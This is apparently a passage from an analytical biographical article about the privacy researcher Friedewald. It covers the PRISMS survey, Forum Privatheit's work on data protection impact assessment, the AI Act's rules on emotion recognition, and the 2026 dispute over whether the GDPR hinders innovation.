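PRISMS was the largest of these projects for which figures are available. CORDIS's *The PRIvacy and Security MirrorS* lists a total cost of €3.56 million, €2.99 million of it from the EU, and a duration from 1 February 2012 to 31 July 2015. The eight partners included Trilateral, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the Dutch research organization TNO and the University of Edinburgh. The polling company Ipsos MORI received more than a quarter of the EU money because the project centered on a survey. Its name is unrelated to PRISM, the secret American surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed in June 2013.

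The PRISMS partners doubted from the start what politicians often assume, that more security requires giving up some privacy and that citizens accept this. The Commission, their client, had also questioned the assumption in its call for proposals. The partners drew on the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who argues that describing this as a balance makes it hard to see who loses liberty. Usually a small number of suspects lose it so that a majority can feel safer. The loss is also certain and immediate, while the gain in security is uncertain and comes later.

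Interviewers telephoned about 27,000 people in 27 EU countries. One question concerned surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), so the interviews took place after Snowden's disclosures, most likely in 2014. The partners described eight situations in short vignettes to avoid asking about "privacy" and "security" in the abstract. These covered football crowds, demonstrations, automatic number plate recognition, the monitoring of extremist websites, police DNA databases, biometric access to a school, the NSA, and internet providers that sell data about their customers.

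In general questions, 87% called protecting their privacy important or very important, and 80% thought that cameras had a positive effect on security. The vignettes produced much more varied answers:

| Situation | View of the practice | Effect on rights and freedoms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of football crowds | 70% in favor | 61% said it helps protect them, 19% saw a threat |
| Security agencies watching extremist websites | 68% in favor, 20% against | 53% said it helps protect them, 22% disagreed |
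| NSA surveillance | 60% against | 57% saw a threat |
| Internet providers selling anonymized customer data | 82% against | 72% saw a threat |

Respondents were almost evenly divided on DNA databases, with 47% in favor and 43% against. The share who saw a threat to rights was 19% for football matches and 30% for demonstrations, although the technique is much the same. In Germany and France, 90% opposed the sale of customer data. Three out of four respondents in Austria, Germany and Greece rejected government monitoring of communications abroad, compared with 60% overall.

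The partners then used ordered logistic regression, which estimates how much a characteristic such as age or trust shifts people towards a more favorable answer when the others stay the same. In most cases, people who worried about their security tended to support a measure, and people who worried about their privacy tended even more strongly to reject it. Trust in the institution that operated the system also increased support in most cases. Education and political orientation had weak effects, while the effects of age and gender varied from case to case. Young adults were generally more accepting than older people, except of monitoring websites to find terrorists.

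The partners concluded that the trade-off model greatly oversimplifies matters and is unsuitable as a basis for policy. The survey supports the claim that the model oversimplifies. People do not seem to trade privacy for security at a fixed rate, since their answers depend on who is watching whom and why. But the survey does not rule out trade-offs. If people were weighing the two, we would expect their support to rise with concern about security and fall with concern about privacy, as it does. CORDIS's *Tools to reconcile European attitudes towards security and surveillance technologies* also reports that, in preliminary analyses, Europeans believed they had to give up at least some privacy to remain secure.

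The second half of the conclusion therefore depends more on legal and moral arguments. PRISMS's lawyers cited the 2013 *Worten* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered an employer's duty to give labor inspectors immediate access to working-time records. The employer had argued that this would open personal data to too many people. The court replied that the employer had to provide access and restrict it to authorized persons, so there was no need to choose between inspection and data protection. This is a good argument against treating every conflict as a trade-off, though some conflicts will remain even after careful design.

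A survey of attitudes has other limits. It records what people say, which may differ from what they do. Of the respondents, 51% had not read websites' privacy policies, and only 13% had ever asked an organization what it held about them. A survey also cannot establish whether a measure works, since the 80% who believed in cameras may be wrong. The lawyers stressed that even a popular measure can violate fundamental rights. Almost three quarters of respondents, for example, thought that body scanners improved security, but another part of PRISMS found that they cause considerable problems for passengers with a stoma, a small minority whose experience hardly affects a European average.

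The partners also built a decision support system, consisting of templates and a spreadsheet, for authorities and companies that want to buy security technology. Users describe the threat, look for realistic alternatives and collect evidence on effectiveness, cost and public acceptance. They use red flags to mark serious conflicts with fundamental rights, examine the effects on privacy and on the people concerned, and consider how to reduce the harm. Users treat privacy and security as separate dimensions but still weigh them against each other, which is a more careful form of the balancing that the partners had criticized. The partners tried the system on a new electronic key system at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, itself a partner, and on smart cameras at an imaginary airport. Neither trial could show whether an authority under pressure after an attack would take the time to use it.

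## Forum Privatheit and his positions on data protection and AI

While PRISMS was still running, Friedewald began coordinating Forum Privatheit, a German research network he has worked on ever since. It started after the Snowden disclosures, and the federal research ministry has funded it since 2014. Unlike the EU projects, the Forum has lasted long enough for its researchers to follow the GDPR from negotiation to daily use and revise their advice along the way.

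### How the network works

The Forum's members have included lawyers and sociologists from the University of Kassel, ethicists from Tübingen, psychologists from Duisburg-Essen and Hohenheim, business researchers from Munich and IT security specialists from a Fraunhofer institute in Darmstadt. The data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has also taken part, which is unusual for a research network because the authority enforces data protection law.

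Since April 2021 the Forum has been part of Plattform Privatheit, which connects ministry-funded projects on privacy and digitalization, especially interdisciplinary ones. The funding conditions specify how each project must cooperate with the coordinators. Fraunhofer ISI coordinates the platform with a group of technology lawyers in Kassel. Universität Kassel lists Gerrit Hornung and Christian Geminn as the leaders of its part and Alexander Roßnagel as the platform's speaker.

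Roßnagel is a law professor who became data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2021. As speaker, he represents the network in public, while Friedewald keeps the projects in touch with each other and organizes their joint publications and conferences. Friedewald signed the call for papers for the October 2026 conference (*CfP*) as coordinator, so he kept the post after the coordination project's planned end in 2025. Their roles overlap, since Friedewald also comments publicly on the network's findings, and the two men edited *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung*, a volume of analyses and recommendations on protecting fundamental rights.

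The network publishes detailed white papers, and shorter policy papers for politicians. It also holds an annual conference and publishes selected talks as a book. Few of these texts give Friedewald's view alone. *Datenschutz stärken, Innovationen ermöglichen* (Roßnagel, Bile et al., 2018) advised the German government on how to carry out its coalition agreement. Friedewald is twelfth of the paper's thirteen authors, eight of whom worked in Kassel.

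### Data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR lists what a data protection impact assessment must contain but leaves the method largely open. Before the requirement took effect, Forum Privatheit pointed out that nobody had settled how to carry out an assessment or which criteria to use, so its researchers wrote a white paper. The third edition, *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung* (Friedewald, Bieker et al., 2017), has seven authors, including Marit Hansen, the head of the Schleswig-Holstein data protection authority. Forum Privatheit (2017) intended it to help companies, public bodies and the authorities that supervise them.

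Friedewald then wrote a handbook for practitioners with Nicholas Martin and four others, which appeared in 2020. Forum Privatheit (2020) summarizes the handbook's procedure in five phases. According to idw, experts had just assessed the risks of Germany's planned coronavirus app on the same basis.

In the initialization phase, the organization determines whether it needs an assessment. The app clearly requires one, because it handles information about infections and is meant for millions of people.

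The preparation phase produces a systematic description of the processing and its context. Each phone sends out changing random codes by Bluetooth and stores the codes of phones nearby. If a user tests positive, their phone can upload its own recent codes to a server. The other phones download them and check for matches. Beyond the software, the context includes the test laboratories, Apple and Google, whose operating systems the app depends on, and employers or restaurant owners who might insist on seeing the app before they let anyone in.

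The execution phase is the assessment proper. The team examines the risks to the people concerned against six protection goals from the Standard Data Protection Model, a method that the German supervisory authorities developed. Three of the goals are familiar from IT security and the other three are specific to data protection. For the app, the risks might look like this:

| Protection goal | What it demands | What could go wrong with the app |
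|---|---|---|
| Availability | The data and functions are there when people need them | The server fails and warnings arrive too late |
| Integrity | The data are correct and complete | Someone reports a false infection and sends strangers into quarantine |
| Confidentiality | Only authorized people see the data | The server records the network address of a phone that reports an infection, which can reveal who is ill |
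| Unlinkability | Nobody combines the data with others or uses them for a new purpose | The police use contact data in an investigation |
| Transparency | Users and authorities can understand and check the processing | Nobody outside can examine the program code |
| Intervenability | People can object, correct and delete | A user has no way to dispute a wrong warning |

In the implementation phase, the organization chooses measures against these risks, puts them into practice and documents them. The app could require a one-time code from the laboratory before accepting a positive test, and the server could delete network addresses immediately. Some measures are beyond the operator's power, such as a ban on making the app a condition of entry, which would need a law. If a high risk remains, the GDPR requires the operator to consult the supervisory authority before starting.

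In the last phase, which the handbook calls the sustainability phase, the team keeps the assessment up to date by setting up regular checks and repeating the work when the system changes. The German app later gained a check-in function for restaurants and events, which created a new kind of record that the first assessment could hardly have covered.

This procedure assesses risks to the people whose data a company processes, whereas companies usually assess risks to themselves. It also counts the company among the possible sources of harm. In April 2020 FIfF, an association of German computer scientists, published an assessment of the coronavirus app and concluded that the main danger came from the system's operators, more than from hackers. An ordinary security review would probably have missed that. The procedure is narrower than the surveillance impact assessment from SAPIENT, which also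 covered wider social and political effects.

Friedewald discussed the limits of the new duty in a 2017 article, *Data Protection Impact Assessment*. He compared it with technology assessment and concentrated on the elements that decades of experience in that field had shown to be difficult, including participation. Article 35 requires organizations to ask the people concerned for their views only "where appropriate", and even then allows organizations to protect their commercial interests. Organizations do not have to publish the result. The organization that wants to process the data also carries out the assessment, so it has an incentive to find the risks acceptable. The duty falls on whoever uses a system, although the manufacturer often made the important decisions years earlier.

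These weaknesses are serious because the method depends so much on judgment. Two teams could fill in the table above quite differently, and without publication nobody outside would notice.

### AI, emotions and chatbots

Much of Friedewald's work on AI concerns software that draws conclusions from faces and voices. With Murat Karaboga of Fraunhofer ISI and four others, he wrote a 2022 study of voice, speech and face recognition for TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment. His related articles also cover software that detects emotions and illnesses.

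Identifying a person and detecting a mood are technically similar, but the second is much harder to check. A system that identifies someone compares a face or voice with a stored sample, and a passport can show whether the match was right. A system that detects emotions usually learns from recordings that other people have labeled as angry, bored or happy. It therefore learns what observers believe, and a polite smile may fool both the observers and the system. A doctor can confirm whether a system has detected an illness correctly, but a correct result may do more harm than a wrong one if it reveals to an insurer or employer a disease that the person wanted to keep private or did not yet know about.

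The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes these uses mainly by place and purpose. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans the police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. It permits emotion recognition elsewhere but classes it as high-risk, so providers must manage the risks, check their data and make human oversight possible.

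The Act deals with illness separately. Its definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, and diagnostic software falls mainly under medical device law and the GDPR's special protection of health data. An employer who analyzes voices for anger therefore breaks a clear rule, but it is less clear whether the AI Act forbids analyzing them for signs of depression, although the GDPR would usually prevent it. Both are much the same intrusion for someone at a job interview, so there is good reason to examine emotions and illnesses together, as Karaboga, Friedewald and their colleagues have done.

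In a July 2026 presentation, *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen*, the Munich law professor Boris Paal says the EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to amend the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of the safeguards for permitted emotion recognition are therefore not yet in force, although the bans are.

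The Forum has also examined AI's effects on public life. Friedewald and four colleagues edited its 2022 volume on AI, democracy and privacy, which grew out of the previous year's conference. The chapters present their contributors' opinions, which Friedewald may not share.

The same applies to the tenth annual conference, which brought about 140 people to Berlin in October 2025. Karaboga, Schmied and colleagues (2026) write in *Meeting report* that much of it dealt with chatbots. Guido Scorza of the Italian data protection authority warned that a few manufacturers could win the trust of millions of people and then manipulate whole societies. He wanted lawmakers to stop regulating minor technical details and give independent authorities more power. The political scientist Katja Muñoz thought democracies were not ready for AI because it makes propaganda faster and cheaper to spread. But she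 also saw benefits, such as helping small parties produce material with few resources, and she proposed AI-supported platforms where citizens could talk to politicians.

Jessica Heesen, an ethicist from Tübingen, argued that chatbots raise expectations of a mutual relationship that they cannot fulfill. People should be able to recognize them as artifacts. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to make clear that a person is dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. That may not help much, since many users of companion chatbots know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Geminn considered the existing rules for such companions often too weak. The participants also noted that the evidence is mixed, as these relationships range from platonic to sexual and may replace human contact or add to it.

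### The 2026 policy paper

By 2026 the political mood had turned against digital regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, including the GDPR. In his call for papers for the next conference, Friedewald asked whether legal rules slow innovation or provide a basis for trust and lasting competitiveness. Three weeks before the conference, Plattform Privatheit answered with a policy paper on innovation, competition and values.

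Its central finding is that the GDPR's effects depend on the industry, the size of the company and the type of innovation. According to Fraunhofer ISI's press release on the paper, *Innovation and Data Protection* (2026), existing empirical research supports neither the view that the regulation is a barrier to innovation nor the hope that high standards automatically bring a competitive advantage. The claim in the German version, *Innovation und Datenschutz*, is more careful. It is only that data protection does not prevent innovation as a general rule ("grundsätzlich"). This wording is better because some individual effects are large. In a 2022 study of Google's app store, Rebecca Janßen and three other economists estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

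The policy paper also argues that success depends less on the amount of data than on their quality, exclusive access to them and the ability to use them. Exclusive access only partly supports this argument, however, because the large platforms often hold the most valuable exclusive data.

Small and young companies face the greatest bureaucratic hurdles. In his own comment, Friedewald says that European standards serve as an international benchmark, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect". But the extra work falls mainly on the medium-sized firms that dominate the European economy and have fewer resources. He adds that large international corporations can use their market power to buy up innovative providers of privacy technology and become even stronger.

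The paper makes six main recommendations. The first is to use the research privilege consistently and extend it in a targeted way. This privilege is a set of exceptions in the GDPR that, for instance, let scientists reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, provided they apply safeguards. The authors also want:

- more support for privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods that train an AI model in several hospitals without moving the patients' records
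- lighter duties for small and medium-sized companies where the risk is low
- more regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under an authority's supervision
- more attention to the long-term effects of innovations on society

Friedewald's remark about takeovers raises a problem with the first item on this list. If large corporations buy the successful providers, public money for privacy technology may strengthen the companies it was meant to challenge. To prevent this, competition authorities would probably have to examine such purchases more closely.

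He also rejects the idea that Europe has to choose between data protection and innovation. He cares most about legal certainty, workable procedures and an innovation-friendly application of the existing rules. The authors likewise attribute more problems to differing interpretations and slow procedures, especially across borders, than to the GDPR itself. This is plausible, but authorities interpret the GDPR differently partly because its own terms are so open.

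More uniform interpretation also has drawbacks. At the 2025 conference, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, defended Germany's system of separate regional authorities. She argued that small and medium-sized companies, which make up 99 percent of German firms, like having an authority nearby, and that nobody can capture the whole system by pressuring one office. She and the business representatives on the closing panel still agreed that data protection needed more coherence and that the EU legislature was mainly responsible for providing it. They wanted modest clarifications, to avoid unsettling companies that had just become used to the rules.

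The news coverage was less careful than the press release. The German financial news agency dpa-AFX headlined its report, *Studie* (2026), with the claim that data protection makes Europe more competitive, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026) repeated the headline. That is close to claiming the automatic advantage that the researchers had ruled out. The agency's opening sentence was more accurate, reporting only that the researchers did not consider lower standards a suitable way to strengthen Europe's digital economy.

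### Bitkom's company survey

Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, published figures on 30 November 2026 that sound very different. *Datenschutz stoppt Innovationen in 6 von 10 Unternehmen* reported that data protection had stopped innovation plans in six out of ten companies, and that four out of ten had given up plans several times or often. Almost half could not use innovations available abroad because of the GDPR. The main figure covers more than the headline suggests. According to Retail-News' *Umfrage* (2026), it includes plans that companies stopped because of data protection rules or because they were unsure how they may use data.

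Bitkom has published this figure for several years, and *Five years GDPR* gives the results for 2023. For the 2025 edition, Bitkom commissioned a representative survey of 605 companies with at least 20 employees (Bitkom 2025), which leaves out the very small firms that the policy paper gives special attention to.

| Year | Stopped plans at least once | Once | Several times | Often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
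| 2023 | 60% | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| 2024 | 61% | 17% | 27% | 17% |
| 2025 | 70% | 17% | 35% | 18% |
| 2026 | 60% | – | about 40% together with "often" | – |

The ten-point drop after 2025 is odd. Companies that have ever stopped a plan still count in later years, so their share should stay roughly level or rise as long as the question stays the same. The drop suggests that the answers also depend on who responds, what they remember and how annoyed they are at the time. *Alle Jahre wieder* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Speicherguide, compares earlier Bitkom surveys and finds many of the complaints almost unchanged. It also concludes that data protection does not prevent projects, which is hard to reconcile with so many companies reporting that it did.

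A survey like this is good at finding plans that never became products, which economists cannot see directly when they count patents, apps or new products. But it does not show how valuable the plans were, whether the companies would have dropped them anyway, or whether some deserved to fail because they would have violated people's rights. It also misses products that exist because of the GDPR, such as privacy software. Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from looser rules. This does not make its figures wrong, but it influences which questions it asks.

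Studies that compare companies or markets before and after the GDPR are better at separating its effect from other causes. But good comparison groups are rare because the regulation applied to almost everyone in the EU at once. An average can also hide the difference between a heavy burden on small firms and a negligible one on large firms. The policy paper summarizes research of this general kind, so its finding of mixed effects and Bitkom's 60 percent can both be right.

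The two sides partly agree on what the problem is. Reviewing its own surveys, Bitkom (2026) reports that 72 percent of companies thought in 2025 that Germany was overdoing data protection, but it criticizes complicated and uncertain implementation, not the fundamental right. *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz*, a Bitkom release from September 2026, names documentation duties as the main burden and reports that data protection hinders the use of AI in half of companies. Friedewald would presumably accept much of the first complaint. However, Bitkom combines rules and uncertainty in a single answer, so its main figure cannot show how many plans could go ahead if lawmakers only made the law clearer, as he proposes, and how many would require weaker protection. The EU institutions have to decide between these options in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, on which Paal expected the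 final negotiations in early 2027.
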